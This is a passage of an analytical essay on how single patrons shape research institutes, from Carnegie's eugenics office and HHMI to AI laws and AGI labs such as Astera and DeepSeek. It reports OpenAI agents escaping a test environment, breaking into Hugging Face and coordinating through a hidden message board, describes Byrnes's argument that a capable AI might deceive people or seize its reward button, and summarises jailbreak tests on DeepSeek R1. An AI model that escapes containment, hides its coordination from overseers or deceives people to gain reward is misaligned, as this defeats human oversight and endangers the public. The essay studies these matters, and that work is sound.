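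In 1923, Carnegie's president, John Merriam, asked Morgan and other geneticists about the work at Cold Spring Harbor, and they told him that most of it was second- or third-rate. He did not send a visiting committee to the Eugenics Record Office there until 1930. The committee criticised the field workers' subjective judgements, but the office carried on. A second panel concluded in 1935 that the research lacked scientific merit. Isaacs, a later Carnegie president, acknowledged this finding and apologised for the research in *Statement on Eugenics Research* (2020).

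Harriman's endowment made it easier to wait. When the office closed, its staff calculated that, after the income from her gift, it had cost the Carnegie Institution very little. They also argued, in notes that the DNA Learning Center holds, that by accepting her money Carnegie "undertook a definite trust", as a university does when it accepts an endowment. They had an interest in saying so, but the argument was plausible. Trustees would have saved almost nothing by closing the office and might have seemed to be breaking a promise to a donor.

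The office stayed open for about four years after the 1935 review. One of the reviewers, the geneticist L. C. Dunn, told Merriam in *L.C. Dunn letter to President Merriam* that universities could probably do most of the same research, but he also praised the office's archive as "a pioneer work". Davenport had retired in 1934, Laughlin was ill, and newspapers were reporting on sterilisation in Germany. Vannevar Bush became Carnegie's president in 1939, made Laughlin retire and withdrew the office's funding, and it closed on 31 December. Allen cannot say how much the scientific criticism contributed, though he finds it hard to believe that it made no difference.

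The people the office harmed had almost no way to stop it, and many of them lived in state institutions. Buck's case reached the Supreme Court, where she lost by eight votes to one. Harriman's decision to hand over control did not help these people either, because independent scientists can endanger others as badly as a patron can.

### Howard Hughes's medical institute

The history of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) shows what outsiders can do about a patron who never gives up control. In December 1953 Howard Hughes set up the institute as a charity in Delaware, with himself as its only trustee. He gave it all the shares in Hughes Aircraft, a major defence contractor, so whoever controlled the charity also controlled the company.

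Hughes had business reasons for this. The Air Force was threatening to cancel his contracts, and the Pentagon was satisfied once a charity owned the company and a manager ran it, according to Ellen Wernick's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*. The institute started $18 million in debt, and for a decade most of what it received from Hughes Aircraft went to repay another of Hughes's companies. It spent less than $45,000 on research in 1954 and averaged less than $3 million a year until Hughes died.

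In 1955 the Internal Revenue Service refused to exempt the institute from tax, calling it "merely a device for siphoning off otherwise taxable income". It granted the exemption in 1957, shortly after Hughes's tool company had lent $205,000 without interest to the brother of Richard Nixon, then vice-president. Commentators suspected a connection, according to CAFE, a news and podcast site, but nobody proved one.

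As trustee, Hughes had almost unlimited power but rarely used it. The Delaware Court of Chancery's 1984 judgment in *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* records that the minute book was empty until 1968, apart from one minor resolution in 1955. A board of medical advisers ran the research. Hughes was by then a recluse who communicated through a handful of aides, and his secretary did not see him after 1961.

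Hughes's advisers worried about who would succeed him. In 1968 a lawyer, Raymond Cook, drafted bylaws that would let the institute's executive committee, on which he sat, name the next trustees if Hughes failed to. Nobody told Hughes, and when he found out, he called it an "obvious misuse of authority". In 1970 he had the bylaws revoked and made Cook resign. He approved new bylaws in March 1971. About two weeks later, another of his lawyers drafted a sentence that would give the committee similar power. The sentence ended up in the bylaws, but there is no record that Hughes agreed to it.

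Hughes died in April 1976 without naming a successor. Two years later, Delaware's attorney general and the administrator of Hughes's estate there asked the court to appoint a trustee. The committee responded by rewriting the institute's charter to abolish the position and take over its powers. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the administrator from the case because only the attorney general could sue to enforce a charity's purposes. The court reasoned that a charity benefits the public at large, and that letting any interested person sue would bring endless litigation. Staff, patients and rival scientists therefore have to persuade the attorney general, an elected official with many other duties, to sue.

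In January 1984 the court decided that Hughes had probably never approved the disputed sentence. It cancelled the committee's takeover and accepted the job of filling the vacancy, which the judge called "no bargain for the Court". He declined to give one person the power that Hughes had held. Under the arrangement that followed, the attorney general chose four trustees, the institute chose four, and those eight chose a ninth.

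The new board sold Hughes Aircraft to General Motors in 1985 for more than $5 billion, which gave the institute the endowment that later funded long appointments for biologists. Research spending rose from $4 million in 1975 to $56 million in 1983 and $230 million in 1988. Spending was already growing while the case was pending, so the court's intervention doesn't explain all of the increase. But under its sole trustee the institute had been slow to do the research it existed for, and independent people took charge only after his death and an eight-year dispute. A Delaware charity can still have a single director. When the Delaware Court of Chancery recently heard a request to appoint a sole director to a foundation after a death, the attorney general objected only to backdating the appointment.

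### What the 1969 rules cover

HHMI also helped bring about the modern law on foundations. From 1962 Wright Patman, a Texas congressman, published reports on more than 500 charities and attacked HHMI in particular for what he called a "ring-around-rosey" of deals with Hughes's companies. He wanted a law that would close every such charity after 25 years. He didn't get it, but the Tax Reform Act of 1969 introduced stricter rules for private foundations.

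Under the Act, a charity is a private foundation unless it is something like a school or hospital or can show broad public support. The usual test requires at least a third of a charity's support over five years to come from government and the general public, and one donor's gifts count towards that third only up to 2 per cent of the total. An institute that receives $500 million over five years, with $450 million from its patron and the rest from thousands of small donors, can count all $50 million of the small gifts but only $10 million of the patron's. That is 12 per cent of its support, so it fails the test, although it might qualify under a looser one, with a minimum of 10 per cent, if it also seeks public donations and has a board that represents the community.

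The test has generally counted gifts from donor-advised funds in full, because the funds' sponsors are public charities. A patron who gives this way, as Musk mostly did to OpenAI, can supply far more than 2 per cent of an institute's money without endangering its status.

A private foundation ordinarily has to pay out about 5 per cent of the value of its investments each year. One that does its own research can instead qualify as an operating foundation, which has to spend most of its income directly on its own work. This rule would have been a problem for Hughes, whose institute owned a huge company and spent very little on medicine.

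The ban on self-dealing forbids nearly all sales, loans and leases between a foundation and its main donors, their families or companies they control, even at a fair price. An insider who breaks the rule pays a tax of 10 per cent of the amount for each year the deal lasts, and 200 per cent if he refuses to undo it. A foundation may still pay a donor a reasonable salary for necessary work, so a donor can legally be the paid director of his own institute. Another rule generally bars a foundation and its insiders from together owning more than 20 per cent of a business.

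HHMI escaped most of this because the IRS accepted that it was a medical research organisation, a separate category for charities that do research with hospitals. HHMI's president, Donald Fredrickson, insisted in The Scientist's *Donald Fredrickson* that "We're not a private foundation". That status required it to spend 3.5 per cent of its assets on medical research every year, but nobody could agree what those assets were worth until the sale of Hughes Aircraft. In 1987 the institute settled by paying the government $35 million and promising an extra $500 million for research over ten years.

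These rules protect charitable money but don't cover the safety of people near a laboratory. An institute could publish honest accounts, pay its patron nothing and spend generously on research while its staff grew a dangerous virus behind a worn filter. The Act taxes "jeopardising" investments, but the term refers to risks to the foundation's own capital. The rule closest to the Eugenics Record Office's conduct is a ban on lobbying by private foundations. Even that ban allows a foundation to publish non-partisan research and to give technical advice when a legislative committee requests it in writing, and Laughlin testified as a committee's own expert.

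Some other American laws on hazards apply whoever is paying. Anyone who keeps certain dangerous germs has to register with the federal government and admit inspectors. But several important safeguards depend on public funding. The National Institutes of Health's rules on genetic engineering bind institutions that receive its funding, and the main federal rules protecting research volunteers cover studies that the government conducts or supports. An institute funded entirely by private money can avoid both, unless another law applies, as the drug laws did to Halford's vaccine.

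### AI laws and the laboratory without revenue

AI laws mostly use computing power and revenue to decide which developers they cover. A laboratory funded by one person's fortune can use a lot of computing power but have no revenue to report.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A chip that does 10^15 useful operations a second would take about 28 million hours to do that many, which would cost about $83 million at $3 an hour. An institute with an annual budget of $100 million could therefore cross the threshold by spending most of one year's budget on a single model.

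Most of the law's duties, however, fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A developer above the computing threshold with no revenue has lighter duties. When it releases a model, it must publish a "transparency report" with basic facts such as the model's intended uses (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It must also report serious safety incidents and may not punish safety staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. But only large developers face the fines of up to $1 million per violation described in the California Legislature's analysis. A laboratory that trains a powerful model but never releases it does not have to publish the transparency report.

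An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030 and set the revenue threshold at $100 million. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill's supporters narrowed it to answer opponents. Neither version of the threshold would cover a laboratory that sells nothing. The "affiliates" clause might, if the patron controls both the laboratory and a company with large sales. It would not cover a laboratory whose patron made his fortune in cryptocurrency or donates to a charity he does not control. From January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, so legislators could close this gap.

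New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, which would have included a laboratory with a patron willing to fund that. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, including a revenue threshold of $500 million, so a patron-funded laboratory that earns less is no longer covered.

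The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of California's figure and costs about $8 million by the same arithmetic. The developer then has to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a laboratory with no turnover can still be fined. But the Act exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. A laboratory in Paris can therefore fall outside the Act until it releases its model. If it is a charity that gives the model away, it could also argue that the release doesn't count as supplying the market, which the Act defines as a commercial activity.

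The newest federal commitments in the United States are voluntary. The White House said in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Nobody has asked small laboratories to do the same. That is sensible for most of them, because their models are far behind those of the six companies and an audit costs money. The case for exempting a small laboratory is weaker once it can train a model near the frontier.

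Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a developer can afford paperwork, and using it spares students and start-ups, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a developer's work is. New York's original measure, the money spent on training, would have spared the same small developers while covering a laboratory with a rich patron.

### Scrutiny that depends on one funder

Much of the outside scrutiny of AI companies comes from non-profit groups, many of which also depend on one patron. Open Philanthropy has directed about $7 billion since 2014, nearly all of it from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune. In November 2025, it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade it.

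In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited Redwood and METR, a group that measures what AI agents can do, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. They found that the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board. The investigators could publish what they learned but could not impose anything on OpenAI.

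TNW argues that such scrutiny increasingly depends on the fortunes of the industry being examined. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's founders and employees could soon reach about $37 billion a year. If AI shares fell, the budget for checking AI companies would fall too. After Anthropic went public in November 2026, its shares dropped below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above it, according to Fortune.

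The patron's own interests also raise questions. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, later joined Anthropic. TNW offers no evidence that these ties affected Redwood's findings, though outsiders would find it hard to tell if a safety group had censored itself to please its main funder.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defends the arrangement. He told the news site Semafor that building safeguards is a natural job for philanthropy because government will not move as fast, and that "you don't necessarily want [the AI companies] regulating themselves". He added that government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep staff. He thinks philanthropy should pay until regulators are ready. He denied favouritism, saying, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

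Berger is right that the obvious alternatives also have problems. The auditors the six companies hire will depend on them for fees, which is a more direct conflict of interest than Redwood's. His argument is a weaker defence of relying on one foundation, because a group with three unrelated funders could move just as fast. Coefficient could also give its most important grantees an endowment. The grantees could then criticise any company, including one their patron had invested in, but Coefficient could no longer stop paying them if their work became bad.

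## AGI projects that depend on one patron

Most laboratories that aim to build AGI get their money from sales or investors. The Astera Institute, a charity in the San Francisco Bay Area, relies on gifts from one man, and the Chinese company DeepSeek relied on its founder's hedge fund until June 2026. A patron's power over such a laboratory depends on who pays for the work, who could stop it, who chose its direction, what the researchers publish, and who checks the laboratory's safety promises.

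### The Astera Institute

Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune from the cryptocurrency projects Ripple and Stellar, set up Astera in 2020 with his spouse, Seemay Chou, a former biology professor. In February 2026, McCaleb announced that the institute would put over $1 billion into brain-inspired AGI over the next ten years (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). Two months earlier, Astera (2025) had promised more than $600 million over a decade to a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who is known for her work on how the brain recognises faces.

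McCaleb wants the neuroscience and AI programmes to inform each other. The neuroscientists plan to fit mice with tiny brain-computer interfaces and record their neural activity during simple tasks, such as navigating a maze. The AI team would use the patterns to create new designs, which would suggest new experiments. The researchers also hope to work with monkeys and people, and to write information into a brain as well as read it, according to QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a republished Forbes article.

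### Astera's money

Forbes estimated McCaleb's fortune at about $3.9 billion and said the $1 billion would come from it. If the $600 million for neuroscience also comes from it, he would owe $1.6 billion, and a 60 per cent fall in his wealth would leave him unable to pay. Cryptocurrencies have fallen that far more than once. But the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Astera Institute* suggest that the researchers' funding is much more secure than this calculation implies.

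| Year | Gifts received | Spending | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $353 million | $0.4 million | $352 million |
| 2021 | $1,320 million | $35 million | $1,690 million |
| 2022 | $131 million | $33 million | $1,737 million |
| 2023 | none | $28 million | $2,004 million |
| 2024 | none | $106 million | $2,622 million |

Astera had received about $1.8 billion by the end of 2022, and its donors cannot take that money back. Spending five per cent of its 2024 assets each year would provide about $131 million, and the two programmes would cost about $160 million a year if the spending were spread evenly. Astera could therefore pay most of the cost of both programmes indefinitely, or the full cost for ten years. OpenAI, by comparison, received $133 million in gifts in its first five years.

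This security depends partly on what Astera owns. It earned about $144 million in dividends between 2021 and 2024, so at least some of its money is in ordinary investments. But its assets grew by 31 per cent in 2024 even though it spent more than it took in, which suggests that some of its holdings are volatile. It is also unclear whether the $1 billion will come out of these assets or be added to them.

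The researchers are at greater risk from McCaleb changing his mind than from a crash, because he is president of the foundation that owns the money and could move it to another charitable purpose. He has also become more involved in the research. Astera's *AGI Program*, a 2025 description of the project, lists him as founder and board member, but by February 2026 he was chief executive of the neuroscience and AGI work. He does not do that job full-time. He spends several days a week at Vast, his space-station company, and in 2024 he worked 15 unpaid hours a week for Astera, according to Grantable's *Astera Institute*, a summary of the institute's tax filing. Vast is also expensive, so it competes with Astera for his money as well as his time.

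As a private foundation, Astera had a minimum payout of $125.8 million for 2024. It made $83.3 million in grants that year, of which $81.7 million went to Renaissance Charitable Foundation and Charityvest, which both run donor-advised funds. Such grants are legal, and the money may since have reached working charities. The tax rules let the public see how rich Astera is, but the funds' sponsors do not have to reveal which account paid which charity, so outsiders cannot trace where most of its 2024 grants ended up.

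### The bet against transformers

McCaleb chose the direction of Astera's AI research himself. Nearly all the leading AI models are transformers, a type of network that companies improve mainly by training larger versions on more data. He expects this method to keep producing results, but he thinks it has left other approaches unexplored and will not reach AGI alone. He thinks transformers are good at prediction but lack planning, decision-making and motivation.

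McCaleb has hired people who agree with him. Dileep George, whom he recruited from Google DeepMind in 2026 to lead the AI research, had already founded two companies on ideas from neuroscience, and he and McCaleb bonded over their doubts about transformers. George's predecessor as the senior AI scientist, Randall O'Reilly, builds computer models of the brain. It makes sense for a brain-inspired laboratory to hire people who believe in the approach, but McCaleb has publicly answered the central research question, as Lowell did with the canals on Mars, and staff who find evidence against his answer may hesitate to tell him.

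Astera has one safeguard that Lowell's observatory lacked. According to Astera's *Neuro-AI*, the team measures its progress on tasks that people still do much better than the best AI. If ordinary transformers learn those tasks and Astera's systems cannot, everyone will be able to see it. The safeguard works only as long as the team keeps the same tasks, and a patron who dislikes the results can choose different ones.

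McCaleb's bet is also less unusual than he suggests. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised $1 billion from investors for a company that builds "world models", systems that represent how the world works. George's researchers are working on world models too. Investors will evidently fund some alternatives to scaling transformers, so Astera's staff might find other backers if McCaleb stopped funding them, though they would probably have to promise a product. George thinks philanthropy is the better source of money at this stage. "Startups have to worry about the next fundraise and the next demo," he told Forbes.

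A ten-year commitment is close to the optimum for exploratory work in Manso's model. Astera tells its AI researchers that they are "unconstrained by the need to secure funding, garner profit, or publish results". They still need to please McCaleb, and neither the announcement nor the programme description sets out how he would decide that the research had failed. The pace may also be fast. Astera's job advertisement *Chief Operations Officer (COO)*, for a manager to expand the neuroscience programme from about 20 people to more than 100, compares the programme to a "high-velocity, venture-backed research company".

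### Astera's rules on publishing

Researchers at Astera may not need a list of publications to keep their jobs, but the institute's Open Science Policy requires them to release code, data and writing as soon as other people can reuse them, under licences that allow almost any use. They cannot spend Astera's time or money on journal articles, because the institute thinks journals are too slow and closed. Astera owns any work that employees leave unfinished when they resign, and promises to publish it.

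Astera's publishing policy commits it to sharing results more openly than most universities do. The policy also removes an outside check, since a journal's reviewers can demand more data or reject a paper. Astera suggests that its scientists seek public reviews after they post their work, but nobody has to write one, and a bad review cannot stop a paper that is already online.

The ban may also make researchers more dependent on Astera. Universities still judge applicants partly by their journal articles, so someone who spends five years there may find it harder to get an academic job. Astera says in the policy that "individual career concerns are secondary to impact" and acknowledges that this may limit who will work there. Companies care less about journals, and an engineer with good public code should have no trouble moving to one.

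Under the policy, privacy or security may sometimes be a reason to withhold work, but researchers who think so must ask Prachee Avasthi, Astera's head of open science. She has spent most of her career campaigning for open publication, and she and Chou co-founded the biology company Arcadia Science. Her expertise is a good reason to ask her how to publish something, but a weaker reason to make her the person a worried AI researcher must persuade that work should be withheld.

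### Who checks the safety promise

Astera's *AI Safety* promises to assess potential harms as the research advances and to "carefully evaluate the implications of releasing code or publishing results". The 2025 version was slightly firmer: it promised to consider safety before any release and said the purpose of assessing risks was "to ensure that we avoid danger". The change may be only stylistic. Neither version specifies what would count as too dangerous, who decides, or whether anyone will learn of the decision.

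As far as Astera has disclosed, nobody outside it checks the promise. Astera's *Leadership* lists the two founders and six senior employees, none of whom has safety in their title, and names no outside board. The law adds little outside oversight of its AI work. Astera sells nothing, so its own revenue would not trigger the heavier duties in California's AI law, even if it trained a very large model. The Food and Drug Administration regulates experimental implants in people regardless of who pays, so the planned brain experiments would get more outside scrutiny than an AI system, even though the AI system might injure people who never volunteered.

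Astera does pay for safety research. Its largest safety effort is Simplex, a group that looks for the geometric structures in which neural networks store information and tries to use them to explain the networks' behaviour. Simplex is now applying its methods to the leading companies' models. These methods could one day help Astera inspect its own systems, but Astera describes Simplex as a research project and does not make it responsible for approving releases.

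Astera's systems are probably too weak for any of this to matter yet. It would be easier for Astera to write down now which results would lead it to delay publication, because no finished system would have to wait. An outside panel with the right to publish its objections would cost a tiny fraction of $100 million a year.

### Would a brain-like AI be easier to understand?

McCaleb regards the brain-inspired approach as a safety measure. The companies that build today's largest models struggle to explain the models' answers. He told Forbes that if an AI works more like a human brain, "there's a better chance we can understand it". He also expects such systems to be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive".

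Tsao's work on vision gives some support to McCaleb's hope that an AI resembling the brain would be easier to understand. She found that the brain represents faces and objects in an orderly geometric code, and an AI with similar codes might be easier to read. But she has shown this only for perception, and people worried about a powerful AI mostly want to know its goals. The resemblance is also of limited help because nobody yet understands how the brain produces intelligent behaviour, which Astera itself calls one of the deepest mysteries of science.

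Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of brain-like AGI, thinks the approach has an open problem that better understanding would not solve. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he bases his argument on a theory of how the brain works. In this theory, most of the cortex starts out knowing nothing and learns during life, while a smaller system centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem supplies innate drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes thinks all human desires, including compassion and a sense of justice, grow out of these drives. One piece of evidence is that neuroscientists have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that direct aggression, and others that direct parenting.

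If Byrnes is right, programmers who copy the brain's learning system will still have to supply the drives by writing a reward function, the part of the program that scores what happens to the AI and so determines what it learns to want. If they reward the AI whenever a person presses a button to show approval, a weak system might learn to be helpful, but a more capable one might learn that it gets more reward by deceiving the person or taking control of the button. According to Byrnes, nobody knows what reward function to write instead, and a wrong choice would produce an AGI that did not care whether people lived or died.

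Programmers normally deal with bad behaviour by switching a system off, changing the code and trying again. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that this works only while the AI is weak, and would eventually fail catastrophically. Byrnes is not reassured by the relative obedience of today's chatbots. They get most of their abilities by imitating human writing and pick up human habits in the process, whereas a brain-like system would learn mainly by pursuing reward.

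Byrnes calls the claim that brain-like AI would be easier to understand than today's models a "red herring". It may be true, he says, but four problems would remain:

- Some learned habits may be impossible to put into words, like the many small tricks of a charming salesman.
- The system would contain millions of learned items, and people could not examine each one closely.
- It would keep changing as it learned, so an inspection would soon be out of date.
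- A laboratory that kept pausing its AI to inspect it would fall behind a careless competitor.

Astera has no customers and could afford to pause for years, which partly addresses the problem of competitors. But under its publishing policy, a rival could take the published design and run it without pausing. According to Byrnes, openly releasing a working brain-like system would be most dangerous after researchers had discovered its learning method but before anyone knew which drives to give it.

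Byrnes has two ideas for the drives. One is to shape the AI's desires directly, for example by making it want to obey the law. The other is to work out how human social instincts operate and build something similar into the reward function. At the end of 2025 he wrote that both had severe problems, which might not be solvable. He worries that social instincts keep people decent only because people live at human speed, among others who can restrain them. An AGI with the same instincts might behave far worse if it thought much faster and had no equals.

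Byrnes's argument relies on the disputed theory that the cortex learns everything from scratch. Many evolutionary psychologists, and some scientists who model the mind with computers, think it contains inborn structures. If so, copying it may be harder than Byrnes expects, or may bring some human motives along with it. The machine he describes also does not exist, and he guesses that it is 5 to 25 years away, while admitting that it could be sooner or later. Still, he and McCaleb are arguing about different things, and both could be right, because people could understand a machine's mind well enough to see that it feels no pity without being able to make it feel any.

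Byrnes's profile on the forum LessWrong described him as a research fellow at Astera in September 2026, and he has thanked McCaleb and the institute for supporting his research since August 2022. The best evidence in favour of Astera's safety culture is that McCaleb has paid Byrnes for four years while Byrnes has continued to tell the public that brain-like AGI, which McCaleb wants to build, could kill everyone, whereas Lowell dismissed Douglass for less. But Byrnes publishes arguments about AGI in general, so his case doesn't show whether Astera would tolerate an employee who objected to one of its own projects. Neither he nor Astera has described him as having any say over what the AI team builds or releases.

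### How DeepSeek outgrew its patron

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023, and until June 2026 the company had no outside investors. Its money came entirely from High-Flyer, a hedge fund Liang had also founded, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). Liang ran the laboratory and controlled the fund. A bad year for High-Flyer could have forced DeepSeek to shrink, and nobody outside had the right to ask how it spent the money.

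Computing and retaining researchers eventually became too expensive for this arrangement, as they had at OpenAI. OpenAI's founders had to bargain with Microsoft, but Liang became the largest investor in his own company's first outside funding round. He put in 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) of roughly 50 billion, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The internet company Tencent supplied about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion.

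The terms gave outsiders little power. According to the Chinese news report *消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元* (杨, 2026), ordinary investors bought into a partnership that Liang manages instead of buying shares in DeepSeek. They get financial information and priority in later rounds, but they have no votes and cannot sell for five years. DeepSeek's managers also checked who was behind the investment funds to keep out unwelcome investors.

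*DeepSeek融资500亿*, a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that Liang increased his direct stake from 1 per cent to 34 per cent before the funding round, and that his direct and indirect holdings together entitled him to 84.29 per cent of the company. It also gives him 100 per cent of the votes, which cannot be exactly right because a state investment fund has some.

The lock-up gives DeepSeek something like the long contract in Manso's model. Investors cannot leave for five years, so they cannot punish an early failure. According to a source quoted by Jiang, Liang told investors again at an online meeting in May that his aim was AGI, and said that DeepSeek wanted to do anything that made its models more intelligent and nothing else. The lock-up binds only the investors, so Liang can still change direction whenever he likes.

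In October, DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in a much larger round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. DeepSeek has not announced the terms, but company registration records show that the new investors hold 17.3 per cent of it through a single partnership and that it is now worth about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. No contributor supplied more than about 9.6 per cent of the money.

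Liang is therefore no longer DeepSeek's patron. Outsiders put in about 30 billion yuan in June and probably more than 100 billion in October, compared with his 20 billion. If he bought nothing in October, he probably still owns around two-thirds of the company. He has kept nearly all of a patron's power while others provide most of the money, and they accepted this because so many of them wanted to invest. DeepSeek reportedly doubled its second-round target from 50 billion yuan because of overwhelming demand.

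The new money may still change the laboratory. Yicai Global reports that attention has turned to whether DeepSeek can produce commercial results to match its valuation. Liang can ignore investors who want such results, at least until he needs more of their money or the lock-up ends.

### The Chinese state and DeepSeek

The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state body, was the only outside investor with votes in the June round. It put 1 billion yuan directly into DeepSeek, about 0.25% of the company's June valuation, so it could not outvote Liang if votes are proportional to investment. The state-owned telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom joined in October, with China Mobile among the largest contributors.

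The Chinese government can influence DeepSeek without owning shares, because regulators require companies to register public chatbots and submit them to a security assessment. This makes DeepSeek accountable to the state, but the rules treat political criticism as a danger alongside crime and fraud, and the state also wants Chinese AI to compete with America's. A regulator with those aims might block a model that discussed the 1989 Tiananmen protests and approve one that gave dangerous help with a computer virus, particularly to users abroad.

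### DeepSeek's open weights and outside tests

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 when it released the weights of R1, a model that reasoned through problems step by step. The licence lets anyone use and change the model. DeepSeek also published a paper explaining how it had trained R1, but did not release the training data. Liang could afford to give the model away because he was paying for the work out of trading profits.

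The same release let outsiders look for weaknesses without asking permission. Within days, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on R1 and reported that it blocked none. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a later version, using a common trick to get round its safety training. The model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

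Neither tester was neutral. Cisco sells security products for AI, and the US commerce secretary used the government's results to argue that American models were superior. But the gap between 94 and 8 per cent is probably too wide for bias to explain. Both tests covered models from 2025 and measured how easily users could get harmful answers, not how much damage those answers could do.

DeepSeek has also published on safety. In September 2025 Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper, after its reviewers had asked for more information about safety, among other things. DeepSeek's researchers rated the model's own safety as moderate, and as better with the filter that the company uses on its website, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out. This shows what journal reviewers can achieve and what Astera gives up by avoiding them, although the review came eight months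 after the weights were public.

### Project Prometheus

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, is co-chief executive of Project Prometheus with Vik Bajaj, a scientist who previously worked at Google's research laboratory for speculative projects. The company wants to use AI to help engineer and manufacture products such as computers, cars and spacecraft. The New York Times revealed its existence in November 2025, when it had $6.2 billion in funding, part of it from Bezos, and nearly 100 employees, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

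Prometheus has a narrower aim than Astera or DeepSeek, and it may not be an AGI project. Forbes grouped it with well-funded AI ventures that have no clear plan for making money. Bezos could pay for everything himself, since $6.2 billion was roughly 3 per cent of his fortune. The other investors therefore have little leverage over him, unless he wants their contacts or advice.

Jeff Bezos also owns the rocket company Blue Origin, which would be an obvious user of the results. Musk's request for OpenAI researchers to help Tesla shows how a patron's other businesses can draw on a laboratory's staff. Such sharing is normal at a company as long as the other shareholders get a fair price. The danger to outsiders depends on what the AI controls, because a mistake by a system that designs cars or runs a factory can injure people directly.

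### Safe Superintelligence and Keen Technologies

Safe Superintelligence has a famous founder but no patron. Ilya Sutskever set it up with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. By September it had raised $1 billion from venture investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, according to Axios' *New bidding war for AI's biggest brains*, although it had no product and planned none except superintelligence. Its founders promised to avoid the distraction of "management overhead or product cycles".

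Safe Superintelligence offers its researchers the same freedom as Astera, but its investors usually expect a return within five to ten years. Axios predicted that the company would worry about running out of cash well before it built a superintelligence, and called the "safe" part of its name a vague aspiration. Money has not been a problem so far, and in 2025 the company raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, even though it had still released nothing. If one fund had lost patience, others would probably have bought its shares.

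Sutskever first planned to build superintelligence in a single step, with no releases along the way. In a November 2025 interview, he said he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it can do and prepare. He made the change himself, and the company's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much it has affected the research.

Keen Technologies is much smaller. John Carmack, who programmed the video games Doom and Quake, started it in 2022 to work on AGI and raised $20 million from investors. He said that he could have written the cheque himself, but that having other people's money at stake would make him more disciplined. The investors' influence still depends mostly on his sense of obligation to them, since he could quickly replace their money with his own.

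Carmack worries less than Sutskever about the dangers of AI. He has said that he does not expect AI to jump suddenly from human ability to something uncontrollable, and a gradual transition would leave time to correct mistakes. That is a reasonable working assumption for a team with $20 million, which cannot afford to train anything near the size of the leading models. The risk would be greater if, as Carmack suspects, AGI needs a fairly short program rather than an enormous budget.

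### The projects compared

| Project | Who pays | Who could stop it | Who set the direction | Openness and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astera Institute | McCaleb, largely through the foundation, which had received about $1.8 billion in gifts by the end of 2022 and held $2.6 billion in assets at the end of 2024 | McCaleb, as president and head of the programme | McCaleb | Must publish its work openly; promises to weigh harms first; how it decides is not public, and it names no outside reviewer |
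| DeepSeek | Liang's hedge fund until June 2026; now mostly outside investors | Liang; the Chinese state | Liang | Released R1's weights and methods but not its training data; did badly in outside safety tests in 2025; terms of the second round not public |
| Project Prometheus | Bezos and other investors | Probably Bezos | Bezos and Bajaj | Had released no model when the press revealed it in November 2025 |
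| Safe Superintelligence | Venture investors | No single funder | Sutskever and his co-founders | States safety as its purpose; research not public |
| Keen Technologies | Investors, though Carmack could have paid | Carmack | Carmack | Carmack doubts that AI will escape control suddenly |

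## Whether a lab without investors is safer

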